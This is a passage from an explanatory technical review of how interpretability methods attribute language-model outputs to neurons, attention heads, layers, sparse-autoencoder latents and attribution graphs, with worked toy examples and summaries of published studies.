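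The benchmark scores attention heads, MLP blocks and single coordinates of their outputs, so agreement for these recipients is weaker evidence about individual neurons like h1. A coordinate of an MLP block's output is a weighted sum over the block's neurons. If those neurons switch on at different points along the route, the sum can change fairly smoothly even though each neuron changes abruptly.

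An older experiment on handwritten digits gave a similar result with a more distant reference, an all-black image. Shrikumar and colleagues took the 10% of neurons in a layer that differed most from their reference activations, reset them to those activations, and compared the change in the output with the sum of the neurons' scores. In the first layer of filters, the average error was 457.9 for conductance and 457.3 for activation change × gradient. In the second, it was 255.5 and 255.3. Activation change × gradient, which uses a single gradient, took 14 seconds, while conductance took 564. However, two methods can make equally large errors without giving the same scores, and this test used only the total for a group of neurons. Shrikumar and colleagues advise against the single gradient in most cases, because it fails where the output has levelled off.

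Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits that several versions produced on six language tasks with GPT-2 small. IG-inputs did about as well as IG-activations. Averaging two gradients, one from each end of the path, did as well as IG-inputs on five of the six tasks. (On the small network, that average gives 0.5 and 0.5.) But a version that moved every component in the model at once did worse than IG-inputs on all but one task, so the choice of path can make the circuits worse.

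These comparisons test which connections a method selects, and quite different scores can lead to similar selections. In the same study, IG-inputs estimated the effect of replacing a single connection only slightly more accurately than attribution patching did, and its rankings matched the true effects less well. Yet it found circuits that were as good or better. Mueller and colleagues say the extra steps approximate those effects better at the expense of speed, but these results suggest that IG-inputs succeeds for some other reason.

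### When conductance and IG-inputs should part

Based on the covariance formula, we should expect the versions to disagree about neurons whose activations change unevenly along the path while the output's response to them also changes. Examples include neurons that switch on partway, like h1, and neurons that rise early and then level off. Both patterns are more likely with a distant reference, because a longer path gives neurons more room to switch on or level off.

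The most extreme case is a neuron whose activation ends at its starting value. Suppose a single input x rises from 0 to 1. h1 rises from 0 to 1 during the first half and falls back to 0 during the second, while h2 = x. The output F is again h1 × h2, so it is 0 at both ends. h2 is low while h1 rises, so the rise adds only 0.25 to F. h2 is high while h1 falls, so the fall subtracts 0.75. Conductance therefore gives −0.5 to h1 and 0.5 to h2, which add up to the true change of 0. IG-inputs gives h1 a score of 0, because its total change is 0, and gives h2 a score of 0.5. These scores add up to 0.5, even though the output didn't change.

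Conductance is of little use for finding out whether the neuron's current activation matters. Since h1 already has its reference value, resetting it to that value would have no effect, and IG-activations correctly gives it 0. The conductance score of −0.5 reflects what happened along a path that the researcher chose, which the model doesn't follow when it makes a prediction.

### A description that doesn't match its formula

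A reader can only tell these versions apart if the description of the path is accurate. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, looked for neurons that help language models to distinguish true answers from false ones. They introduce their method as an integral along the straight line from X′ to X, and define these as the baseline input and the actual input. That describes conductance or IG-inputs. But the formula for the path is

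γ(α) = n_baseline + α × (n_input − n_baseline)

where n is the activation of one neuron. The path therefore runs through activations, and so does the explanation that follows the formula, in which the neuron's activation shifts gradually from its baseline value to its actual one.

On the small network, the sentence about inputs gives scores of 0.75 and 0.25 if read as conductance, or 0.5 and 0.25 if read as IG-inputs. The formula gives 1 and 1 if the software moves one neuron at a time, or 0.5 and 0.5 if it moves a whole layer together. Either is consistent with the formula because other neurons don't appear in it.

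The mismatch does not invalidate the main result. Li and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero and tested the models on questions with one true and one false answer. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, suppressing the 37 selected neurons lowered accuracy from 62% to 43%, while suppressing 37 random neurons left it at 62%. The selected neurons therefore affect the answers, whichever path was used to select them. But a researcher who rebuilt the method from the sentence about inputs could select different neurons, and would not know whether the model or the formula caused the difference.

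## What is measured when an output is attributed to heads and layers?

Researchers who study transformers often score parts larger than neurons, such as attention heads, MLP blocks and whole layers. This is called component attribution, and it usually measures a component's contribution to the logit of the next token or to the difference between two logits. The common methods read the contribution off the final residual stream, replace the component's output and rerun the model, estimate the effect of that replacement from gradients, or fit a linear model to many runs with different parts switched off. These methods can give the same head very different scores on the same prompt. Several of them are input attribution methods applied to components under a new name.

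### Direct logit attribution

The residual stream at the last token's position is the sum of everything the components have added there. To get the logits, the model rescales this sum to a standard size (a step called LayerNorm, or a close relative of it) and multiplies it by the final matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, hold the rescaling factor at its value from the actual run. The remaining steps are linear, so the logit of a token t splits into one term per component:

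logit_t = Σ_k u_t · c_k + constant

Here c_k is the output of component k at the last position, and u_t, the direction of token t, is that token's row of the final matrix after rescaling. Each term is one component's direct logit attribution. For example, if a head's output is (3, 1) and the direction for "Mary" is (0.5, 0.5), the head adds 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 2 to the logit of "Mary". In real models these vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries.

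Direct logit attribution needs only one run, and the scores from all the layers add up to the logit, apart from the constant. But it leaves out any effect a component has by supplying information to later components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that a component at an earlier token's position has no direct effect, because the model reads its prediction only from the last position.

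### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, an average or some other value and lets the rest of the model respond. In activation patching, the replacement comes from a run on another prompt. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, explains it with GPT-2 small and the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The right answer to this clean prompt is "Mary". A corrupted prompt has "Mary" in place of the second "John", which makes "John" the right answer. The target is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The procedure is:

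1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store all its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with its stored clean value.
4. Record how far the logit difference has moved towards its clean value.

Nanda repeats the last two steps for the residual stream at each layer and position. In the early layers, patching the position of the second subject, where the prompts differ, restores the clean answer. In the late layers, patching the last position restores it. The change happens around layers 7 and 8, where a group of heads moves the information from one position to the other.

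The two prompts are otherwise identical. Components that recognise English text, or that predict a name should come next, do much the same in both runs, so patching them has little effect. A low score therefore means that the component carries little of the difference between these two prompts, not that the model could answer without it.

The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Moving a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, while moving a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean one was necessary. In the small network, F = h1 × h2. If we restore only h1 in the reference (corrupted) run, F stays at 0 because h2 is still 0. If we reset only h1 in the actual (clean) run, F falls from 1 to 0. So h1 scores 0 in the first direction and 1 in the second. If the output were max(h1, h2), the scores would be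 reversed.

Nanda also warns that in the John and Mary task, a patch that only destroys the model's preference between the names looks like half a recovery. The logit difference is about as negative on the corrupted prompt as it is positive on the clean one, so removing the preference brings it to zero, about halfway between the two.

### Direct and total effects

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses two definitions from causal inference. The total effect of changing a component is the change in the output when later components can respond. The direct effect is the change in the output when all other components keep their values from the original run. Ablation measures the total effect, while direct logit attribution measures the direct effect of setting the component's output to zero, if the rescaling factor stays fixed.

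Suppose that head A adds 2 to the logit of "Mary", and that a later head B adds nothing unless A is ablated, in which case it adds 1.5. Direct logit attribution gives A a score of 2. Ablating A lowers the logit by only 0.5, because B makes up the other 1.5. B scores 0 on both measures. But ablating both heads lowers the logit by 2, so the drops from ablating each head separately add up to only a quarter of the drop from ablating both.

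Nanda describes a case of this kind in GPT-2 small. Heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. When researchers remove one of them (head 9 in layer 9), the direct contributions of some later heads rise.

A different mechanism gives A the same two scores. Suppose B subtracts 1.5 from the logit whenever A adds 2, and does nothing when A is off. Ablating A removes both contributions, so the logit again falls by 0.5. McGrath and colleagues call this erasure. Erasure leaves only 0.5 of A's contribution of 2 in the intact model, whereas a backup head leaves all of it. Researchers can tell the two apart by B's direct score in the intact model, which is 0 if B is a backup and −1.5 if it erases.

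### How much do later components compensate?

McGrath and colleagues measured both effects in a version of the language model Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played professionally. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on each of 15 other prompts, and recorded the logit of the model's preferred answer.

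They expected ablating a layer to have a larger effect than the layer's direct effect, because ablation removes that direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, a form of backup. Late MLP blocks normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, a form of erasure, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

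The compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where the direct effect of the ablated layer explained 92% of the variance in the response of later layers. That percentage doesn't measure how much of the loss the model made up, which was greatest in the middle layers, at about 70% of the lost logit. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off parts of the network at random during training and that researchers had suspected was the reason models learn to compensate.

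Rushing and Nanda ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens from its training data, replacing one head's output at a time, and then repeated the experiment on other models. Many heads in later layers showed compensation, but it was partial on average and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the logit rose after the ablation. An average like the 70% in Chinchilla is therefore a poor guide to any single prediction.

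Part of the compensation comes from the final rescaling rather than from heads or MLP blocks. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges what is left. Suppose a token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the rescaling enlarges the rest by 2%. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so it has fallen by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate of around 30% for the contribution of rescaling, but they describe this both as a share of the head's direct effect and as a share of the compensation.

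Small groups of neurons in the last MLP block also accounted for some of the compensation. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. These neurons had often been erasing the head's contribution, and they differed between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

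More recent evidence suggests that layers also partly cancel the output of earlier layers when no component has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers in seven families of models during ordinary runs. In five families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's output pointed partly against that of the layer before, mainly in the first two thirds of the network. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. If the two outputs have equal length, the later one therefore cancels about a fifth of the earlier one. When the researchers doubled a layer's output, the next layer's output opposed it more strongly, so the opposition was a response to that output.

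Patrawala and colleagues compared whole output vectors rather than their components along a token's direction, so we can't tell how much of a direct logit score the next layer typically cancels. Still, a layer's large direct score may reflect a contribution that the next layer mostly cancels. GPT-2 did not show the pattern, which is a reason for caution about applying findings about GPT-2's components to newer models.

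McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an output belongs to the layer that normally produces it or to the parts that would take over. Rushing and Nanda likewise find it unclear what the "true effect" of a fully compensated head would be. In the backup example, A produced the 2 in the actual run, but removing A would lower the output by 0.5. Both figures are correct, and which one to use depends on whether the goal is to explain the prediction or to edit the model. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about finding circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they often rank near the top even when their scores are much too low, although components near the cut-off may be wrongly included or excluded.

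### Attribution patching and its failures

Activation patching needs a separate run for every activation. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates all the results from two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation:

score = (a_other − a) · ∂F/∂a

where a is the component's activation, a_other is its activation on the other prompt, and F is the target. This is gradient × input with a component in place of the input and a second prompt in place of zero. The idea is older than the name. Kramár and colleagues cite work from 2016 and 2017 that used a similar approximation to prune networks, and Mozer and Smolensky had already estimated the effect of removing a unit from a slope in 1988.

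Nanda takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt, and Kramár and colleagues take it on the clean one. In the small network, that choice determined whether each neuron scored 0 or 1. In tests on GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the estimates were good for the outputs of heads but poor for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP block. Estimates from a gradient are reliable only for small changes, and replacing the whole residual stream is a large change. The first MLP block works much like a second embedding of the token, so its output probably jumps between distinct values instead of varying smoothly.

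Kramár and colleagues identify two ways in which attribution patching can miss an important component. One occurs when attention weights are near their limit. Suppose a head attends to two tokens and its score for the first is 8 higher than its score for the second. The softmax function then gives the first token an attention weight of 0.9997. If the other prompt reverses the difference to −8, that weight falls by 0.999. But the softmax curve is almost flat at the starting point, so multiplying its slope by the change of 16 gives a predicted fall of only 0.005. They address this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model, which takes less computation than two additional runs.

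The other failure occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 2 and the indirect effect through later components is −1.9, the total is 0.1. A 5% error in the indirect effect makes it −1.995 and the total 0.005, a twentieth of the true value. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the gradient calculation once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting scores. They call the method with both corrections AtP\*.

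Blocking gradients also changes what the score measures. In the erasure example, blocking the layer that contains B leaves A with its direct effect of 2, so the average is higher than the total effect of 0.5. The score is useful for finding components to examine more closely, but it no longer estimates the effect of ablation.

Kramár and colleagues intend AtP\* for such a search. Activation patching can later show that a component scored too high, but nobody will check one that scored close to zero. Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and counted how many runs each method needed to find and confirm the most important components. Attribution patching did better than alternatives such as patching random groups of components, and the corrections improved it further. The test used only the order of the scores, so it provides no evidence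 that their sizes are accurate. To limit the risk of missing an important component, they also patch random groups of the remaining components and calculate an upper bound on any effect still undetected.

### From relevance propagation to RelP

Researchers had already used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to score components, for example when pruning networks, before it entered attribution patching in 2025. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula for attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient from LRP:

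score = (a_other − a) · ρ

LRP calculates ρ with a separate rule for each type of operation in the network. For transformers, the rules treat attention weights and the rescaling factors in LayerNorm as constants. When the model multiplies two quantities, each receives half the credit. The rules are designed to keep the total relevance the same from layer to layer, much as completeness requires the total to equal the change in the output.

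Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with activation patching in eight models, using 100 pairs of prompts like the one about John and Mary. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's advantage was smaller for attention outputs. In a separate test on circuits for matching verbs to their subjects, RelP did about as well as integrated gradients (IG) with ten steps, with less computation.

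Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so scores that are all half the correct size would still correlate perfectly with the correct ones. In the small network, the rule for products gives h1 and h2 scores of 0.5 each, ignoring the sign, which add up to the rise in F of 1. But resetting either neuron changes F by 1, and attribution patching at the actual input estimates this change exactly. A method can therefore keep the total constant without predicting the effect of a patch, or the reverse. RelP also treats attention weights as constants, so it leaves out any influence a component has by changing where later heads attend.

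### COAR

The methods so far score a component from a single replacement or an estimate of one. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, instead want scores that predict what happens when many components are missing at once. They define component attribution more narrowly than most researchers do, as a set of weights w_i and a constant b for which

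output after ablating the set S ≈ b + Σ w_i, summed over the components not in S

COAR (component attribution via regression) estimates the weights for one example at a time. It sets the parameters of a random group of components to zero, runs the model and records the output. After many runs, it fits the weights by linear regression. This is essentially LIME with components in place of input features, except that COAR counts all runs equally in the regression and always ablates the same share of components.

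Shah and colleagues treated the 22,720 filters of ResNet-50, an image classifier, as its components and ablated 5% of them in each of 100,000 runs. They measured the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. They then predicted the results of new random ablations of the same size. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true results, compared with 0.34 for scores from ablating one filter at a time. Conductance and internal influence did worse than both.

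This comparison favours COAR because it is fitted to the same kind of ablation that the test uses. A score for removing one filter from an intact model doesn't measure the effect of removing 1,136 at once, which is 5% of the filters. On a smaller classifier, COAR was fitted with 10% of the filters ablated. Raising the share to 15% lowered the correlation only from 0.74 to 0.68, so the scores don't depend closely on the exact share.

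The scores were also good enough to guide edits. Ablating eight of the 22,720 filters lowered the classifier's accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and left its overall accuracy intact. For another model, the researchers had added a blue square to half of the training pictures of airplanes. Adding the square to test pictures reduced accuracy to 37%, and ablating 25 components raised it to 84%.

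Returning to heads A and B, where B is a backup that adds 1.5 when A is gone, all the methods give defensible scores:

| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | 2 | 0 |
| Ablating one head | 0.5 | 0 |
| Attribution patching, if B responds gradually | 0.5 | 0 |
| Attribution patching, if B responds only when A is nearly gone | 2 | 0 |
| Linear fit, each head off in 5% of runs | 0.575 | 0.075 |
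| Linear fit, each head off in 50% of runs | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The scores for attribution patching use zero as the replacement and ignore the sign. They depend on how B responds, because the method captures that response only through its slope in the intact model. If B's output rises by 0.75 for every 1 that A loses, the combined slope is 0.25, and multiplying by 2 gives the correct total effect of 0.5. If B does not respond until A has almost disappeared, the slope misses the response, and A gets a score of 2. The linear fits assume that the two heads are switched off independently. Only these fits give B any credit, because they include runs in which A is already missing. B's score rises when components are ablated more often, so the share of ablated components is part of what a COAR score means.

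### Why components are not simply more inputs

Gradient × input, LRP and LIME all work on components with little change to the mathematics, but the interpretation changes more. A researcher can alter one pixel without changing the others, but altering a head in an early layer changes the inputs of later heads, so the researcher has to decide whether to let those heads respond. Ordinary inputs don't require this decision, so they have no separate direct and total effects of this kind. Generated text is an exception because earlier tokens influence later ones, so the researcher again has to decide what to hold fixed.

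Scores also can't always be added when one component depends on another. Suppose an early head detects that "John" appears twice, and a later head uses this information to add 3 to the logit of "Mary". If the later head adds nothing without the early one, ablating either head lowers the logit by 3. The two scores add up to 6, although ablating both heads would lower the logit by only 3. Nanda notes that attribution patching scores can be added for heads in the same layer but not for a head in layer 7 and another in layer 8. Direct logit attribution can be added across layers because it divides up the final residual stream. In this example, however, it gives the later head 3 and the early head 0, so its scores don't show the detection step.

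Replacing an activation can also put the model into a state that no input would produce. In the small network, setting h2 to 0 while h1 stays at 1 creates such a state if both inputs must lie between 0 and 1, because h2 is then 0 only when x1 is 0, which makes h1 0 too. Rushing and Nanda warn that a model's response to such states can be erratic, and that some apparent compensation may be a side effect of this. They recommend either avoiding replacement with zero, which tends to change the size of the residual stream most, or holding the rescaling factor fixed. Kramár and colleagues take replacements only from real prompts, but combining an activation from one prompt with the remaining activations from another may still create a state that no input would produce.

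Input attribution has a version of this problem, since a photograph with a grey square over the dog's face is also unusual. But a person can judge how strange the photograph is by looking at it, which nobody can do with a list of 4,096 activations.

If the word "John" gets a high score, a reader immediately knows what the model responded to, but a high score for head 9 in layer 9 only identifies a place in the network, and someone still has to find out what the head does. McGrath and colleagues note that only a network's inputs and outputs have an obvious meaning. They add that MLP blocks that erase earlier contributions may have no clear meaning in terms of the input, because these blocks respond to the model's own computations.

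Researchers must also choose how finely to divide the model. Shah and colleagues allow components as large as an attention block or as small as a single parameter, while Kramár and colleagues split each head into four parts. Individual neurons may be the wrong unit. Kramár and colleagues cite growing evidence that meaningful units correspond to directions in activation space, each spread over many neurons.

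## What is a "feature" in feature attribution?

Researchers often call such directions features, and call scoring them "feature attribution". In explainable AI, the same phrase means scoring parts of the input, such as pixels, tokens or table columns. A reader who sees that a feature contributed 0.8 to an output therefore needs to know whether the feature is part of the input or a direction inside the model.

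### Several meanings of one word

In DeepMind's *'Feature' is overloaded terminology*, Lewis Smith distinguishes three meanings of "feature" in interpretability research: a property of the input, the pattern of activity a network uses to represent that property, and a unit of a tool that searches for such patterns. Input attribution adds a fourth, a part of the input such as a token. This differs from Smith's first meaning because a property of a text, such as being in English, may not belong to any one token.

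| Meaning of "feature" | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| An item of the input | The token "Dallas" | The format of the input |
| A property of the input | The text is in English | A person's description of the data |
| A direction in the model's activations | The direction that represents English text | The model's own training |
| A latent in a learned dictionary | Unit 3242 of a sparse autoencoder | A second round of training, on the model's activations |

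Smith proposes reserving "feature" for the property and its representation, and using "latent" for the learned unit. Calling the unit a feature assumes that it captures the model's representation well. With separate terms, one can say that a model represents the Golden Gate Bridge feature along some direction, and then ask whether any latent captures that direction well.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) keep the word "feature" for latents because they think it better describes the role these units play in a computation. That is reasonable for the tool they use, in which latents replace neurons. But Smith's worry is about the original model, and one of their experiments supports that worry. They wrote twelve prompts that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all twelve. Larger dictionaries had narrower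 latents. A score for one latent therefore covers only part of what a person would call the "during" feature.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists four internal objects that researchers call features: single neurons, directions, dictionary elements and the nodes of a circuit. It contrasts these uses with causal representation learning, where researchers assume that real hidden factors generated the data and study when a method can recover them. Interpretability researchers usually don't assume this. The paper itself defines a feature as any subspace of a representation, and treats its meaning as a separate question that needs its own evidence.

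### Scoring a latent

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on another model's activations. It rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x = Σ_i f_i v_i + b + ε

Here f_i is the activation of latent i, which is zero for most latents, and v_i is that latent's decoder direction. The term b is the same for every input, and ε is the error, the part of x that the dictionary does not capture. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the small language model Pythia-70M, with 64 times as many latents as x has entries. The errors still accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations.

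Raising f_i slightly moves x along v_i. The slope of the target F with respect to the latent is therefore the dot product of v_i with the gradient at x, and multiplying by the activation gives the score:

score_i = f_i × (v_i · ∂F/∂x)

This is gradient × input with a latent as the recipient and zero as the reference. It estimates how much F would fall if the latent were set to zero. If the reference is the latent's value on a second prompt, the result is attribution patching with the opposite sign.

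Take the attention head whose output of (3, 1) added 2 to the logit of "Mary", where the gradient was (0.5, 0.5). Suppose an SAE rewrites the output as 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8), with an error of (0.4, 0.2). The two latents score 1 and 0.7, and the error scores 0.3. A different SAE might rewrite the same output as 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), with no error and scores of 1.5 and 0.5. The model, prompt, target and formula are the same in both cases, so the scores differ only because the dictionaries do.

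The formula for a token is nearly identical, with the token's embedding in place of f_i v_i. But a token is in the prompt whatever method the researcher uses, and anyone can read it. To interpret a latent, someone has to study the texts that activate it. A latent's activation may also depend on many earlier tokens, so its score doesn't show which words mattered. An advantage of latents is that zero is a natural reference for a unit that is usually off, while a missing word has no obvious value.

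### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues use these scores to find circuits made of latents. They insert the SAE sums into the model and treat every latent and every error, at each token position, as a node. They then score the nodes, keep those above a threshold, and do the same for the connections between them.

For example, they compare "The teacher" with "The teachers" and take the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is" as the target. They call the effect of replacing a latent's value its "indirect effect", because the change in the prompt affects the output through the latent. McGrath and colleagues call the same calculation the total effect of a component.

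To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained. Fewer than 100 nodes, counting only from layer 2 onwards, preserved most of it. But some of those nodes were errors, and each error is a whole vector that nobody can interpret. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The circuit they examined by hand, for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", had 86 nodes and preserved only 21% of the performance.

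Marks and colleagues gave better evidence that the scores are useful by using them to reduce a classifier's reliance on a spurious clue. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then inspected the latents in the classifier's circuit and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to the task. On balanced data, accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. The repair required no examples in which gender did not predict profession. The person could make it because the scores were assigned to interpretable latents, which a heatmap over the words would not have provided.

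### Attribution graphs

SAEs describe activations, but they don't simplify the MLP blocks that turn one layer's activations into the next. The effect of one latent on a later one still passes through thousands of nonlinear neurons. Ameisen and colleagues therefore replace the MLP blocks as well. Their method produces an attribution graph for one prompt:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the outputs of the MLP blocks using a small number of active latents. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of that layer's block and every later one. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million latents.
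2. They put the transcoder in place of the MLP blocks. The result is the replacement model. In an 18-layer research model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident.
3. They adapt the replacement model to one prompt. They add back the transcoder's errors as constants, and fix the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. This local replacement model gives exactly the original output on that prompt.
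4. They create a node for each token's embedding, each active latent at each position, each error and each likely next token.
5. They calculate the edges between nodes.
6. They remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

The edge from a source s to a target t is

A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

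where a_s is the activation of the source. The weight w adds up every linear route from the source to the target, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads, but not through other latents. An edge is therefore a direct effect. The incoming edges of a latent add up to its input before its activation threshold. If two latents and an error supply 1, 0.8 and 0.3, the input is 2.1.

With attention and rescaling fixed, everything between two latents is linear, so gradient × activation, integrated gradients and removal would all give the same edge. They give different results over longer chains because each latent has a threshold. To measure influence along a chain, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges, scale each node's inputs to add up to 1, and multiply the shares along each route, much as CAGE does for generated tokens.

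### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to a sentence that Claude 3.5 Haiku had to finish by naming the capital of the state that Dallas is in, which it correctly gave as "Austin". The researchers read the texts that activated each latent and grouped latents with related meanings by hand. In the resulting graph, "Dallas" latents activate "Texas" latents, and "capital" latents activate latents that promote naming a capital. The "Texas" and capital-naming latents then both activate latents that promote the word "Austin". The graph also includes a shortcut that skips the "Texas" step.

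Input attribution could have given high scores to "Dallas" and "capital", but it could not have shown the Texas step, because the word "Texas" isn't in the prompt.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" latents weakened the "Texas" latents and led the model to name other state capitals, but hardly changed the latents for naming a capital. Suppressing the latents for naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" latents in the Dallas prompt with "California" latents identified from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

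### Why attention went where it did

An edge between two token positions passes through attention heads. The graph includes what those heads carried, but it treats their attention weights as fixed, so it doesn't show why the heads attended where they did. The edge values are exact, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, but they omit any effect a latent has on attention patterns.

An attribution graph sometimes leaves out the step that matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the output. This is correct but unhelpful, because it doesn't show how the model selected that word from all the others. Similarly, when the answer to a multiple-choice question is B, the graph leads from the letter B in the question to the letter B in the answer and omits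 the step in which the model identified the right option. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this by making the attention score itself the target. Before the softmax, a head's score for attending from position q to position k is a product of the two activation vectors with a fixed matrix W between them. Writing both vectors as sums of latents gives

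score(q, k) = Σ_i Σ_j f_i(q) × f_j(k) × (v_i · W v_j) + terms for constants and errors

Each term belongs to a pair of latents, one at each position. If their activations are 2 and 3 and the bracket is 0.5, the pair contributes 3. Kamath and colleagues call these contributions QK attributions, after the "query" and "key" positions. They also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge. To keep that calculation manageable, they replaced the transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. As a result, the edges again pass through the nonlinear MLP blocks and may hold only close to the prompt being studied.

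In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads attended to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-and-uncle latents on "Sally" only in these heads' attention calculations, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and gave generic names for aunts. They had to alter 3% to 10% of all heads to do this, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the others. They suspect that the other heads compensate when they are not frozen, as McGrath and colleagues found for whole layers.

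Two graphs can also look alike when the model's answers are opposite. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, strong edges start from broadly similar latents on the word "banana", but different attention heads carry them. One set of heads attends when the colour and the object match, and another when they clash. Replacing yellow with red in these heads' inputs made the first set attend less and the second more, which changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

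QK attributions explain the scores before the softmax, but the final attention weights depend on how each position's score compares with the others. A head may attend to one word because its score for another is low, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand. Errors can also hide earlier steps in the computation. In the multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues traced the answer to latents for a correct option, but errors obscured how the model had computed those latents.

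Other groups have changed the attention layers themselves. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, a 2025 paper, describes retraining GPT-2 so that most attention connections have no effect. On average, accounting for 90% of an edge then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads. The research group OpenMOSS has trained substitutes for both attention and the MLP blocks. In 2026 Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs, added this method for the model Qwen3-1.7B and used it to redraw the Dallas example with attention nodes.

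Standard graphs also leave out inactive latents. Lindsey and colleagues found latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku that promote declining to answer. The model suppresses these latents when it recognises a name. It answers partly because they are inactive, but a graph of active latents doesn't show this.

### From the substitute back to the original model

The local replacement model matches the original output because the researchers add the errors back, so the match isn't evidence that the latents explain the output. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any chain traced back to it stops there. Ameisen and colleagues therefore report two measures. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that they can trace back to the prompt's tokens. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring the share of direct input to the important nodes that comes from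 tokens and latents.

On a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the graph had a completeness score of 0.80 but a replacement score of only 0.61. The replacement score is lower because errors accumulate along a chain. If 80% of the input is explained at each of two steps, only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% leads back to the tokens. Separate transcoders for each layer, which tend to produce longer chains, scored 0.78 for completeness and 0.37 for replacement. Better training has brought modest gains. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) raised the replacement score by 0.04 by sharing the budget of active latents across layers instead of fixing it for each layer.

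Unusual inputs make the errors worse. When Ameisen and colleagues studied a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so they could not trace why the model refused. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reports an experiment that changed a single fact in a model's weights but kept the old transcoder. On prompts about that fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3 and completeness by only about 0.06. Someone who checked only completeness could have missed that the transcoder no longer fitted the model on those prompts.

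A substitute with low error may still work differently from the original. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produce a graph in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" latents reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merges the repeated "Copenhagen" latents into the first layer, so this interaction disappears from its graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model contains this interaction, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it.

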